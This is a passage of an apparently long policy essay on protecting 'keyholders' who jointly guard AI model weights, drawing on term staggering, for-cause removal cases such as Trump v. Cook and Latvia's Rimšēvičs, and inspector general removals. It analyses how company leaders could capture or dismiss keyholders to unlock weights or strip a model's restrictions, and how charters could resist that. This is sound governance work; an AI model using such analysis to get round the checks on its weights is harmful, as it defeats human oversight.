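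Research on the European Union's Court of Justice, where judges can be reappointed, is less clear. Hermansen and Naurin (2026), in *Shaping the Bench*, dispute the common view that renewable terms reduce independence, because governments deciding whether to reappoint a judge rely partly on the opinion of the judge's colleagues. Yet they also found that governments consider ideology, and that secret voting doesn't protect judges from losing their seats over it. A keyholder would be even more exposed if the company could trace who withheld approval. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, caution that courts are hard to compare and that the benefit of non-renewable terms is difficult to prove. Even so, a single term removes an obvious reward for compliance, and its only drawback is that some good keyholders can't serve again.

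An expired term can create the same problem as a renewable one. Many offices let a member stay on, or "hold over", until a successor arrives. Stephen Miran joined the Federal Reserve Board in September 2025 to finish the term Adriana Kugler had resigned from, which expired at the end of January 2026. He stayed until Kevin Warsh took the seat in May.

*Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) found that a quarter of the commissioners who left during George W. Bush's first term had stayed after their own terms expired. Many commissioners from the opposing party do this to deny the president an appointment. It works because the Senate has to confirm a successor and is often slow to do so.

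A company that appoints keyholders without anyone's consent would face no such delay. It could leave a compliant keyholder in an expired seat for years and immediately replace one who refused, so any keyholder whose term had expired would in effect serve at will.

A short holdover with a firm end is safer than banning holdovers altogether, which would leave seats empty and risk a lockout. The appointer could choose each successor six months before the term ends, when nobody knows what requests are coming. If the appointer fails to choose by then, the old keyholder could stay for at most 60 days after the term ends while the default appointer fills the seat.

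### The first seven terms

Seven keyholders who start on the same day with terms of the same length will all leave on the same day. The first terms therefore have to differ, for example from one year to seven. When the Federal Reserve Board took its present form in 1936, its first members received terms of different lengths, which is why President Franklin Roosevelt had to reappoint Marriner Eccles, the chair, in 1940 and again in 1944. A lottery should determine who gets the short terms, because a company free to choose would give them to the keyholders it trusts least.

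Giving the first keyholders terms of different lengths doesn't make them independent. Roosevelt chose every member of that first board, and Devins and Lewis note that a president who fills a new commission can lock in its policies well into the next presidency. If lab leaders choose the first seven keyholders, staggering protects those choices too. An independent appointer who then takes over must wait for three terms to expire before it can appoint the three keyholders needed to block access by refusing. That takes up to three years if one term expires each year, and up to six if one expires every two years.

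### How long staggering has delayed control

Researchers have measured the effect of staggering most directly on company boards. On a staggered board, usually a third of the directors face election each year. A hostile bidder, who wants to buy a company against its directors' wishes, generally has to win a majority of the board first, because the directors can otherwise block the purchase with a "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive to buy a large stake without their consent. Winning a majority of a staggered board takes two annual elections, so the bidder waits between one and two years.

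Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied 92 hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. No bidder won control through elections against a staggered board that it could not legally bypass. Such a board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61% and cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34% to 14%.

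The delay helped the medical device company Circon, for example. U.S. Surgical made a hostile bid for it in August 1996 and won two board seats in October 1997. One Circon director had urged the chief executive to hold out because "something will happen". Before the next board election, another company bought U.S. Surgical and the bid ended.

Lab leaders can wait out staggered terms more easily than a hostile bidder can. A bidder has to keep an offer open while the target's value changes, could buy a different company, and must persuade shareholders to vote for its candidates twice. A chief executive who appoints keyholders already runs the company and needs no election. The takeover figures therefore probably overstate what staggering would achieve for keyholders. Staggered boards also protected directors whom shareholders had good reason to replace. Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that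 they cut shareholders' returns by 8 to 10% at companies facing hostile bids. A staggered body of keyholders would be just as slow to replace if its members were lazy or captured.

American presidents resemble lab leaders more closely, since they make appointments as part of the job and can wait a while for results. Devins and Lewis examined twelve commissions from the presidency of Warren Harding (who took office in 1921) to that of George W. Bush. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority of a commission's members. On a five-member commission with staggered five-year terms, the third term expires after two to three years, so the delay was roughly what such a schedule would produce.

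However, presidents had a majority from their own party after nine or ten months, because they inherited members who already agreed with them. A president who succeeded someone from the same party needed one or two months, compared with 13 or 14 after a change of party. These inherited allies, the c in the keyholder arithmetic, shortened the wait by more than a year. The wait has since grown, and Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each needed about 20 months for a party majority, partly because the Senate had become slower to confirm nominees.

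After a change of party in the White House, commissioners from the opposing party left about four and a half months before their terms ended, while those from the president's own party left 11 months early. This is somewhat reassuring, because keyholders who expect an unfriendly successor may also stay closer to the end of their terms.

### When AI moves faster than the terms

AI models improve within months, so making lab leaders wait five years to get five friendly keyholders may seem like more protection than anyone needs. By then, rivals may have built better models than the one the leaders wanted to unlock.

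That is a fair point about any single model, but the keyholders guard each new model in turn, so the leaders' progress in gaining compliant keyholders carries over from one model to the next. Leaders who start with none in 2027 and gain one a year will have five by about 2032. They will then control access to that year's models, which could be far more dangerous than today's. Staggering gives outsiders time to notice a run of friendly appointments and object, so it's much less useful if nobody publishes the keyholders' names and ties.

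Fast progress also makes very long terms unattractive. A specialist who began a 14-year term in 2012 would have started five years before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Keyholders need to recognize when a routine-sounding request to retrain a model would remove its restrictions, even though they don't have to build models and can hire advisers.

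Seven-year terms, with one expiring each year, seem a better choice for a body of seven. They bring in someone with recent knowledge every year, and judging by the Federal Reserve's record, few people would have served 14 years anyway. The drawback is that when everyone serves a full term, leaders who start with no appointees have to wait only five years instead of ten. This matters less if the charter prevents the company from making appointments.

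### Staggering without protection from dismissal

Staggered terms delay lab leaders only if they have to wait for a seat to open. If leaders can dismiss keyholders at will, staggering doesn't delay them, because they can replace five keyholders in a single day.

Bebchuk and colleagues counted a staggered board as effective only if the company's charter established it, shareholders could remove directors only for cause, and shareholders couldn't add seats and fill them. Of the 56 staggered boards in their sample, 11 didn't meet these conditions. Keyholders need the same three safeguards against lab leaders. The number of seats must be fixed because lab leaders could otherwise add five keyholders who would supply all five approvals.

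The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove its members only for cause. President Trump fired three of them in May 2025 anyway, and a fourth later resigned. Piper recounts in *Dismantling Independence* that this left one person exercising the whole commission's authority.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that Federal Trade Commissioners could be removed only for cause, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The statute still sets seven-year terms, but the President can now remove a commissioner without cause before the term ends. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038, stay in office while her case continues.

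Terms also need protection from amendment. In 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye issued a decree deleting the clause that gave the central bank's governor a five-year term. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) reports that he then dismissed three governors, in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Lab leaders who can amend the custody charter could delete a keyholder's seven-year term just as easily.

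## Writing a for-cause clause and choosing who judges it

A seven-year term is secure only if nobody can dismiss the keyholder early without a good reason. The for-cause clause has to say what counts as a good reason, and the charter has to say who decides whether a keyholder has given one. Procedure and evidence can matter more than the clause's wording. In two recent disputes, over a Federal Reserve governor and the head of Latvia's central bank, the office-holders won because the other side had skipped the procedure or failed to produce evidence, and neither court needed a full definition of misconduct.

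### Four wordings

| Wording | Where it comes from | What it covers | How lab leaders could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | Federal Trade Commission Act | Poor work, absence, abuse of the office | Call repeated refusals "inefficiency" |
| "For cause", with no definition | Federal Reserve Act | Whatever a court later accepts | Make almost any accusation and wait for a court to rule |
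| Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job | Statute of the European System of Central Banks | Grave wrongdoing, long illness, loss of eligibility | Control the conditions |
| "For cause", with the written agreement of at least seven of nine governors | US postal law, for the Postal Service's inspector general | The same as "for cause" | Win over seven governors |

The Federal Trade Commission wording ties removal to how someone does the job, so a false statement on a private loan application would be hard to use as grounds for removal. Its weak point for keyholders is the word "inefficiency", because a company could argue that someone who has turned down nine requests in a row is holding up the business.

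The European wording lets a government replace a governor who is too ill to work without alleging misconduct. Its weak point is the word "conditions". If a keyholder needs a security clearance that the company grants, the company can withdraw the clearance and then dismiss the keyholder for not having one.

The Postal Service rule does not define "cause", but it requires seven of the nine governors to agree to remove the inspector general. No more than five governors may belong to the same political party, so seven votes always include at least two from outside it. The rule requires seven votes even when seats are vacant, so nobody can remove the inspector general when three seats are empty. The rule would be much weaker without the party limit. At a company, for example, a founder who had picked all nine directors could usually find seven to agree.

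### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In 2021, the year before she joined the Federal Reserve Board, Lisa Cook took out two mortgages 14 days apart, on properties in Michigan and Georgia. Her accusers say she told each lender that the property it was financing would be her main home for the next year, which often earns a borrower a lower interest rate. On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing her of fraud. Within half an hour, President Trump wrote online that she must resign. On August 25 he sent her a letter of dismissal that cited "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct" and, at a minimum, "gross negligence". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), no president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111-year history.

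Cook sued, and on September 9 a federal district court ordered the Board to let her keep working while the case went on. It held that "cause" meant only conduct in office, and that the Constitution entitled her to notice and a hearing before she lost the job. An appeals court declined to suspend that order, but one of its three judges dissented, arguing that fraud is a strong reason to remove someone.

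The government then went to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it 5–4 on June 29, 2026, ten months after the letter. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting any of the government's main arguments would in effect turn for-cause protection into at-will employment.

One of those arguments was that only the President could judge what counted as cause. The majority agreed that only the President can decide to remove a governor, but held that courts decide what "cause" means and whether the President has shown it.

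The government also argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook argued for the opposite extreme, a short list of causes such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both and called for a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The main question is whether the charge really shows that the governor is unfit for the post, or whether the President wants a "more congenial" replacement. Roberts added that if any past or present misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would have that in mind when they voted.

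The majority held that judges can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit, rejecting the government's last argument, that a court could at most award back pay once the case was over. To stay in office, she needs a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for which she must show, among other things, that she will probably win.

Cook won on a narrower point. The majority held that an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection is entitled to proper notice and a chance to reply before dismissal, and that a post demanding her resignation provided neither. She should have had some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and an exchange of letters would have been enough.

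Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed with nearly all of this. He read "for cause" as the weakest protection Congress could have given, found no right to a hearing in the statute, and thought the protection itself unconstitutional. The other dissents were mainly about timing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, objected to settling so many new questions on an undeveloped record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the constitutional question was outside the case, and saw "serious tension" with the same-day decision that ended for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission.

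The ruling left open whether the allegations are true, whether they would amount to cause, and how far conduct before appointment can count. It also left Trump free to try again, and he did. ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported on August 7 that the White House had demanded a response from Cook. *Cook denies 'intentional wrongdoing' as Trump seeks ouster* (Volkova, 2026) reported that she denied any intentional wrongdoing in a letter the White House received on August 26.

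This second attempt gave Cook a chance to reply, which she did not have the first time. But her reply went to the same President who had already tried to fire her, and the Court conceded that it might not change his mind. A hearing before the accuser mostly delays the removal and creates a record for a judge to review.

A keyholder also can't count on the "substantial threshold". The Court based it on the Federal Reserve's unique history and role, and a judge could easily read the bare words "for cause" more loosely in a private company's charter.

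### The Latvian governor

In February 2018 Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe to help a private bank. It released him on February 19 but banned him from working as governor and from leaving the country without permission. He also sat on the ECB's Governing Council, so Latvia had in effect suspended one of the people who set interest rates for the euro area.

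Rimšēvičs and the ECB both used their right to challenge a governor's removal at the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. These were the first cases of that kind. Latvia replied that it hadn't removed Rimšēvičs. According to the case note *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (2020), Latvia argued that the ban was temporary, that only parliament could dismiss a governor, and that a deputy with the same legal guarantees could do the job in the meantime.

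The judges disagreed because even a temporary ban puts pressure on a governor, especially when the authorities may lift it depending on how he behaves. A government could also escape review by imposing one temporary ban after another. Latvian law allowed this ban to last 22 months, which was about all that remained of Rimšēvičs's term.

The judges accepted that a criminal investigation may require suspending a governor, for instance to stop the governor from obstructing it. But there must be "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019). That is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction, and Latvia still didn't meet it. Latvia first resisted handing over material from the investigation, claiming confidentiality. At the hearing,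 the Court's president asked for the supporting documents. Latvia sent 44, but the judges found nothing in them to support the accusations. Latvia then offered further evidence without saying what it was, and the judges refused it.

On February 26, 2019, the Court annulled the ban. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, one of its legal advisers, had recommended that it only declare the ban unlawful, which would have left Latvia to lift it. The annulment took effect at once, and Rimšēvičs went back to voting on the Governing Council until his term ended that December.

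A Latvian court then convicted Rimšēvičs in December 2023, sentencing him to six years in prison and banning him from public office for five years (Central Banking, *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*). According to the prosecutor, a shareholder of Trasta Komercbanka offered him a paid holiday in Kamchatka in 2010 in return for help with the financial regulator, and two years later he asked for €500,000 for more help and received half (LA.LV, *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča*). An appeals court upheld the sentence on September 1, 2026 (Daily Baltic, *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case*, 2026). Rimšēvičs denies the charges and said that day that he would appeal again, so the conviction was not yet final.

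### What it costs to protect the wrong person

Opponents of for-cause protection can cite this case. If the Latvian courts are right, a man who took bribes spent ten more months helping to run the euro because judges in another country put him back in office. Opponents can also point to Peter Kazimir, who was still head of Slovakia's central bank three months after a court convicted him of offering a tax official a €48,000 bribe, according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB’s Kazimir Appeals Bribery Conviction at Slovak Supreme Court* (2025). Kazimir also says he is innocent.

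For-cause protection will sometimes keep a bad keyholder in place, and the drafters of a charter have to accept that. How much harm this does depends partly on how the accuser handles the evidence. Under the European test, Latvia could have suspended its central bank governor, Rimšēvičs, if it had shown the judges in Luxembourg enough evidence. Quoted in nra.lv's *Arī otrās instances tiesa lemj, ka Rimšēvicam un Martinsonam jāsēž cietumā* (2026), Rimšēvičs asks why Latvia never gave those judges the evidence that its own court later found sufficient to convict him. He offers this as a sign of his innocence, but it could equally mean that the protection did as much harm as it did because Latvia presented its case badly. Some of the evidence may also have come later.

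The harm a corrupt officeholder can do also depends on how much power one person has. Rimšēvičs was one of 25 members of the Governing Council. One corrupt keyholder can't open a five-of-seven lock or keep it shut alone, but removing one honest keyholder who refuses to open it may be enough to get it open. A charter should therefore lean toward keeping a keyholder whose integrity is in doubt.

That reasoning has limits, because each corrupt keyholder leaves a thief with one fewer person to bribe or threaten. Keyholders may also learn where the weights are stored and what a model can do, and any one of them can sell that information without anyone else's agreement.

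The most dangerous corrupt keyholder is probably one the lab's leaders have bribed, and they won't bring a charge against that person. So the other keyholders and the outside appointers, not just the company, need the right to bring charges.

### Listing the grounds

A closed list limits removal to the grounds it names, while an open list ends with a phrase like "or other good cause". An open list can cover misconduct that nobody foresaw, which is especially useful for a job that doesn't exist yet. But lab leaders would have the most use for the open phrase, and they can afford to spend a year in court over its meaning. If a closed list has a gap, the keyholder's term still ends eventually, and the missing ground can be added to the charter for later appointees.

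A closed list for keyholders might allow removal only if the keyholder:

1. knowingly gave the key share, or confidential information about the weights, to someone with no right to it;
2. took money or another benefit from anyone with an interest in a request;
3. knowingly approved a request that the charter requires keyholders to refuse;
4. repeatedly failed to answer requests by the deadline, or refused to help issue a share to a properly appointed successor;
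5. has been unable to do the job for 90 days;
6. has acquired a tie that the eligibility rules forbid, and hasn't given it up within 30 days;
7. lied about something important, or hid it, in a written declaration before appointment.

A keyholder who goes to prison for an unrelated crime would fall under the fifth ground.

The clause should then state explicitly that refusing a request is never cause for removal, and neither are the reasons for refusing or the number of past refusals. This is needed because a company's lawyers may start from an executive's employment contract, which often lists failure to follow lawful instructions as cause. Under that definition, a keyholder could be dismissed for the first refusal.

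The rule protects both honest and stubborn refusals. A keyholder who refuses every request, even a harmless one to move the weights to a safer building, keeps the seat. With one such person among seven, the company has to persuade five of the other six, which is inconvenient but possible. But a keyholder who took a rival's money to refuse can be removed for the bribe, whichever way they voted.

Approvals don't get the same immunity, because the company can repeat a request that keyholders wrongly refused, but a wrong approval may be impossible to undo. The difference gives keyholders a reason to refuse when in doubt, which will sometimes delay the company. The word "knowingly" still protects a keyholder who approved a bad request by honest mistake.

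#### Conduct before appointment

The Cook case shows why a charter should define when a keyholder's past conduct is grounds for removal. Without limits, lab leaders can respond to a keyholder's refusal by searching through decades of their tax returns, loan applications and social media posts. But excluding past conduct entirely would protect a keyholder who hid a fraud conviction, even though someone who knew about it could blackmail them.

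A written declaration is a reasonable compromise. Before appointment, each candidate answers specific questions about convictions, debts, financial interests and past work for AI companies. Whatever they disclose can't be grounds for removing them later, since the appointers knew about it and chose them anyway, but a serious lie or omission can. The questions have to be narrow, because almost anyone could fail to give a complete answer to "Have you ever done anything that might embarrass the company?"

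Under this rule, an accusation like the one against Cook would count only if the form had asked about false statements to lenders and the keyholder had knowingly given a false answer. Whether the form should ask is debatable. Mortgages have little to do with guarding a key, but lying to a lender bears on honesty, and the job is mostly about being trustworthy.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

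At the Federal Reserve, the President decides first whether there is cause to remove a governor, and a court may correct the decision afterward. A charter that copied this would let the chief executive remove a keyholder before a court reviewed the decision, and that may be enough time for the chief executive to take control of the AI model's weights.

A company's board is a little better as a judge, and requiring a supermajority helps if the board has enough independent directors to block a removal. If seven of nine directors must agree, blocking takes three. The drafter should count the directors who owe their seats to someone other than the founder or chief executive, because if there are only two, the founder already has the seven votes.

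The other keyholders know the work best, but they make poor judges of a colleague because they can have a stake in the result. Suppose unlocking the weights takes five of seven keyholders, and four want to unlock them while two don't. The seventh keyholder's decision settles the matter, so the other six all have a stake in whether that person stays. They also already have a say in the succession wherever issuing a successor's share takes five of them.

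That leaves an outside panel. Three members would be enough, perhaps two retired judges and someone with a technical background. The outside appointers would choose them for fixed terms before any dispute began, and the company would pay their fees into a separate account in advance. A panel costs money even when it has nothing to do, and its members may understand the technology less well than the people appearing before them. It still looks like the best choice, because it can rule before the keyholder loses the post.

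The panel's decision should take effect automatically, as annulment did in the Latvian case. A dismissal without a ruling from the panel should be void, because if it were merely wrongful, the company could pay damages and still get into the weights. The remaining keyholders may decline to issue the successor's share until the panel has upheld a charge. After that they must issue it, and the fourth ground on the list applies to any who refuse.

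Any other keyholder, and the body that appointed the accused keyholder, should also have the right to contest a removal, because the accused may be frightened or tired, or may have accepted money to leave quietly. The ECB could sue Latvia in its own name, so the outcome didn't depend on one governor's willingness to fight. *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* welcomes this feature.

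#### The burden of proof

The accuser should have to prove the charge, and "clear and convincing evidence" seems about the right standard for removal. American civil courts use this standard, which means that the charge is highly probable, though not beyond reasonable doubt. Waiting for a final criminal conviction would take too long. Rimšēvičs's case was still open eight and a half years after his arrest, which is longer than a keyholder's whole seven-year term. Trump's letter to Cook used too low a standard, because he wrote only that there was reason to believe she "may have made false statements".

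Companies will often say, as Latvia did, that their evidence is confidential. Sometimes they will be right, since security logs can reveal how to break into a system. The charter can deal with this by requiring panel members to pass any necessary vetting, run by someone other than the company, when they take the post. After that, evidence the panel hasn't seen doesn't count. The accused keyholder must also learn enough of the evidence to answer it.

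Deadlines matter as much as the standard for removal. Cook waited ten months for her ruling, and Rimšēvičs waited a year. A charter could give the keyholder 14 days to reply to a written charge and the panel another 30 to decide. If the panel rejects a charge, the accuser should need important new evidence to bring it again. Otherwise a company with a large legal budget can wear a keyholder down.

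### Who holds the share in the meantime

The accused keyholder should keep both the share and the vote until the panel rules. The charter has to state this, because American courts have reached different answers when officials asked to stay on during a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service compares several recent cases. Cook stayed in office, and so did Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office. But the Supreme Court allowed the government to keep Gwynne Wilcox off the National Labor Relations Board while her case continued, partly to avoid the disruption of repeated removals and reinstatements.

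If there are real signs that a keyholder is passing secrets to a foreign government, nobody should have to wait 44 days to act. The charter therefore needs an emergency suspension, with limits tight enough that lab leaders gain nothing by using it.

One panel member would always be on call and could suspend a keyholder after seeing sufficient indications of serious misconduct and an immediate risk. The suspension would cut off the keyholder's access to confidential information, and the panel would put the device that holds the share in a sealed store that the company can't open. The suspension would end after 14 days unless the full panel extended it, which it could do only once, until the deadline for its ruling. Nobody would replace the keyholder during the suspension.

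Most importantly, the suspended keyholder's vote would count as a refusal. The company would still need five approvals, now from the six remaining keyholders. If only four keyholders were willing to approve, suspending one of the others would still leave the company one approval short.

Suspending a keyholder can lower the threshold if the charter sets it at "two thirds of the keyholders in office". Two thirds of seven, rounded up, is five, but two thirds of six is four. If software enforces this rule and four of the seven keyholders want to unlock the weights, suspending one of the three who refuse would let them do it. Splitting the key itself avoids the problem, because five shares remain necessary whatever the charter says, but the charter should still give the threshold as a fixed number.

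If a suspended keyholder's vote counts as a refusal and that keyholder would have approved, the company loses an approval it might legitimately have had. Three suspensions at once would block all access, including for an urgent repair. These risks are tolerable when a suspension lasts two weeks, but much less so when it lasts six months.

Longer suspensions might call for a substitute. In July 2018, while the Latvian case was pending, the vice-president of the Court of Justice ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate to sit on the Governing Council for him. Because the choice was his, the government couldn't use his absence to put in someone friendlier. But a keyholder's substitute would need a new share, which takes five other keyholders to issue, so appointing one is hardly worth it for a few weeks.

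### A leak accusation after a refusal

Suppose a company asks to copy its full weights to a data center that has no outside monitoring. Four keyholders agree and three refuse. The next morning, the security team reports that a confidential assessment of the model has reached a journalist, and that one of the three who refused had opened it a week earlier.

Leaking secrets is serious and closely related to the job, so it would count as cause under all four wordings in the table. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on who examines the evidence. If the chief executive is the judge, the keyholder could be removed the same day and a willing successor could supply the fifth approval.

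If an outside panel judges the case, the chief executive files a charge with it and asks for an emergency suspension. The panel member on call asks who else opened the document and learns that 40 other people did. Having opened it isn't enough evidence against any one of them, so the keyholder keeps working.

Now suppose the evidence is stronger. The company gave each reader a copy with slightly different wording, a common way to trace leaks, and the journalist's quotations match this keyholder's copy. The panel member orders the suspension. The keyholder can no longer read confidential documents and their vote counts as a refusal, but the request still has four approvals.

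At the full hearing, the keyholder points out that the company made the marked copies, keeps the logs and administers the laptop on which the keyholder read the document. A company employee could have sent the keyholder's copy to the journalist. The panel should have an outside examiner check the records before it relies on them. If the examiner finds that several administrators could open the file, the evidence probably isn't clear and convincing, and the keyholder gets the sealed share back.

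If the examiner instead finds messages from the keyholder to the journalist, the panel should remove the keyholder, even if the company searched the logs only because it was angry about the refusal. In Cook's case, the Supreme Court asked whether the charge shows unfitness or is a way to get a more congenial replacement. That question is less helpful here, because both can be true. The charter can make the motive matter less by keeping the company from benefiting from the removal. The body that appointed the leaker would choose the successor, and the company couldn't repeat the refused request, or one much like it, for six months.

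The keyholder might also have sent the assessment to a regulator, believing that the company was hiding a danger, and the regulator's office might have passed it on. The charter should state that reporting a concern to the panel, another keyholder or a public authority responsible for AI safety is not a leak. Going directly to a journalist is harder to excuse, because the people the keyholders are guarding the weights against could read the published story.

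## What notice and reasons achieved for United States inspectors general

Many companies would resist letting an outside panel decide whether they may dismiss a keyholder. The obvious compromise is a notice-and-reasons rule, which requires a company to give notice and reasons for a dismissal but does not limit the grounds. American inspectors general have worked under such a rule for decades, and since 2020 two presidents have tested it in very different ways.

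Inspectors general audit their departments' spending, investigate misconduct, and report to both the department's head and Congress. Congress set up the system in the Inspector General Act of 1978, a few years after Watergate. There are now 70 such posts, according to a summary by the political news service Legis1 of an August 2026 congressional report. Inspectors general can't stop a department from doing anything, so they depend on other people to act on their reports. A keyholder who refuses a request blocks it, which gives lab leaders a stronger motive to remove keyholders than most presidents have had to remove inspectors general.

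### The rule in 2020

Under the original law, a president who removed an inspector general had to tell both houses of Congress why, but could do so afterward. In 2008 Congress required the president to send the reasons in writing at least 30 days before the removal, but did not restrict what those reasons could be. The House had first passed a stricter version, with seven-year terms and nine permitted grounds for removal. The Senate dropped it after a panel convened by the head of Congress's audit office raised concerns about for-cause protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020).

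The 2008 rule had three gaps. First, it did not say how much a president had to explain. In June 2009 Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, who oversaw the agency that runs national volunteer programs, and wrote only that he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in him. A White House lawyer gave senators a longer explanation five days later, but a federal court held that lost confidence was reason enough.

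The rule also covered only removals and transfers, not other personnel actions "otherwise authorized by law", which arguably included putting an inspector general on paid leave. And it did not clearly protect acting inspectors general, who run an office while the permanent post is vacant, sometimes for years. President Trump used all three gaps within six weeks in April and May 2020.

### Atkinson and Linick

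Two of the five officials he moved against had Senate confirmation, so the notice rule protected them.

In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning Trump's dealings with Ukraine, which helped start the president's first impeachment. On April 3, 2020, Trump wrote to the Senate that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Atkinson and would remove him in 30 days. But Atkinson lost his duties that same day because the White House put him on leave, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Independent Inspectors General Are Essential for a Lawful Federal Government*. Eight senators from both parties wrote to ask for proper reasons and for a justification of the leave.

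The letter contained very little explanation, but Trump told reporters the next day that Atkinson had done "a terrible job" and had taken "a fake report" to Congress. The public therefore learned the real reason almost at once, but this made no difference because the law allowed the president to remove an inspector general for that reason.

Stoddart (2020), in *Here are the 4 inspectors general ousted by the Trump administration*, reports that State Department inspector general Steve Linick was investigating whether Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had used staff for personal errands, such as walking the dog and picking up dry cleaning. Linick was also examining Trump's use of emergency powers to supply weapons to Saudi Arabia. On May 15, Trump gave Congress 30 days' notice of Linick's removal, again citing only a loss of the "fullest confidence", and Linick too went on leave at once.

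Congress therefore got its 30 days' notice in both cases, but neither man could use the time to finish anything.

### Fine, Grimm and Behm

The other three were acting inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service found nothing in the law on vacancies that expressly limited a president's power to replace such officials. As far as is known, Trump gave Congress no formal reasons in any of the three cases.

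Glenn Fine had run the Defense Department's inspector general's office for four years when, on March 30, 2020, the head of the inspectors general's council chose him to chair the committee overseeing more than $2 trillion in pandemic relief. The law reserved that chair for the inspectors general of nine named offices. On April 7, Trump made the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general the acting head of the Defense office as well. Fine stayed there as deputy, so he had not been dismissed from the government, but he no longer held the post that qualified him for the chair, and he lost it before starting the work.

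Christi Grimm, at the Department of Health and Human Services, had issued a report on supply shortages and testing delays at about 300 hospitals. Trump attacked her at a televised briefing and announced on May 1 that he would nominate Jason Weida to the permanent post. Stoddart counts this as an ouster, but Weida needed the Senate's consent and never got it. Grimm stayed, and the Senate later confirmed her.

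On Friday, May 15, the day he removed Linick, Trump also replaced Mitch Behm, the acting inspector general at the Department of Transportation. The new acting inspector general, Howard Elliott, continued to run the department's pipeline safety agency under Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao. House Democrats said that the office Elliott took over had been investigating whether Chao had favored Kentucky, the state her husband, Mitch McConnell, represented in the Senate.

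Trump put Atkinson on leave, took away Fine's qualifying post and replaced Behm without needing anyone's agreement, and each move took effect within a day or so. His nomination of Weida, the only move that required someone else's consent, failed.

### What Congress changed, and what it turned down

After the removals, congressional committees opened investigations and legislators proposed changes to the rule, but neither Atkinson nor Linick was reinstated. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Proposals Related to the Removal of Inspectors General* (2020) counted at least nine distinct proposals by December.

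The stronger proposals would have required cause for removal. H.R. 6984 allowed removal only for permanent incapacity, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony conviction or conduct involving moral turpitude, a knowing violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, or inefficiency. The president would also have had to send Congress documents supporting the charge. The House passed a pandemic relief bill containing the same grounds on the day Trump removed Linick, but they never became law. Another bill would have allowed lawsuits by a removed inspector general, the office's staff, and anyone harmed by what the department did while the post was vacant.

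Congress instead followed a milder Senate bill, S. 3994, which still allowed removal for any reason but tightened the procedure. It became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense act. The table compares Trump's methods in 2020 with the rules since then.

| Method in 2020 | Rule since December 2022 | What a president can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a loss of confidence | The notice must give a "substantive rationale", with detailed and case-specific reasons | Give any reason, including anger at an investigation |
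| Start leave on the first day of the notice period | No leave during the notice period unless the inspector general's presence is a threat; at other times, 15 days' written notice before leave | Decide personally that there is a threat |
| Replace an acting inspector general overnight | 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons | Replace the person on day 31 |
| Bring in a manager from the same department | The office's first assistant takes over, or someone else who works in an inspector general's office | Look for an agreeable person among the staff of some 70 offices |

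The amendments also require the acting inspector general to tell Congress, within 15 days of a removal, what the office was working on at the time. This makes it harder to quietly end an investigation by removing the inspector general, though it doesn't protect the inspector general from removal.

### Two careful notices

Joe Biden was the first president to use the new rule. On March 29, 2024, he told Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. The White House explained that a committee of fellow inspectors general had found "credible evidence" that Dickman abused staff and had tried to obstruct its investigation. In May, Biden gave notice that he would replace the acting inspector general at the Commerce Department, after the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House committee asked him to.

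These notices told Congress more than earlier ones had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024). They were also easier to believe because they relied on investigations by people outside the White House. Here the rule worked as its supporters had hoped, letting a president remove someone who had apparently behaved badly, without a trial and without much suspicion that the president was protecting himself.

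But Biden also put Dickman on leave the same day, by finding that his presence threatened legitimate government interests. The finding may well have been right, since an official who is obstructing an investigation could do much more obstructing in 30 days. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had led the senators' protest over Atkinson, objected that Biden hadn't properly explained the decision. The first removal under the new law had used its exception for threats, and the president decided both to remove the official and that the exception applied.

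### The email of January 24, 2025

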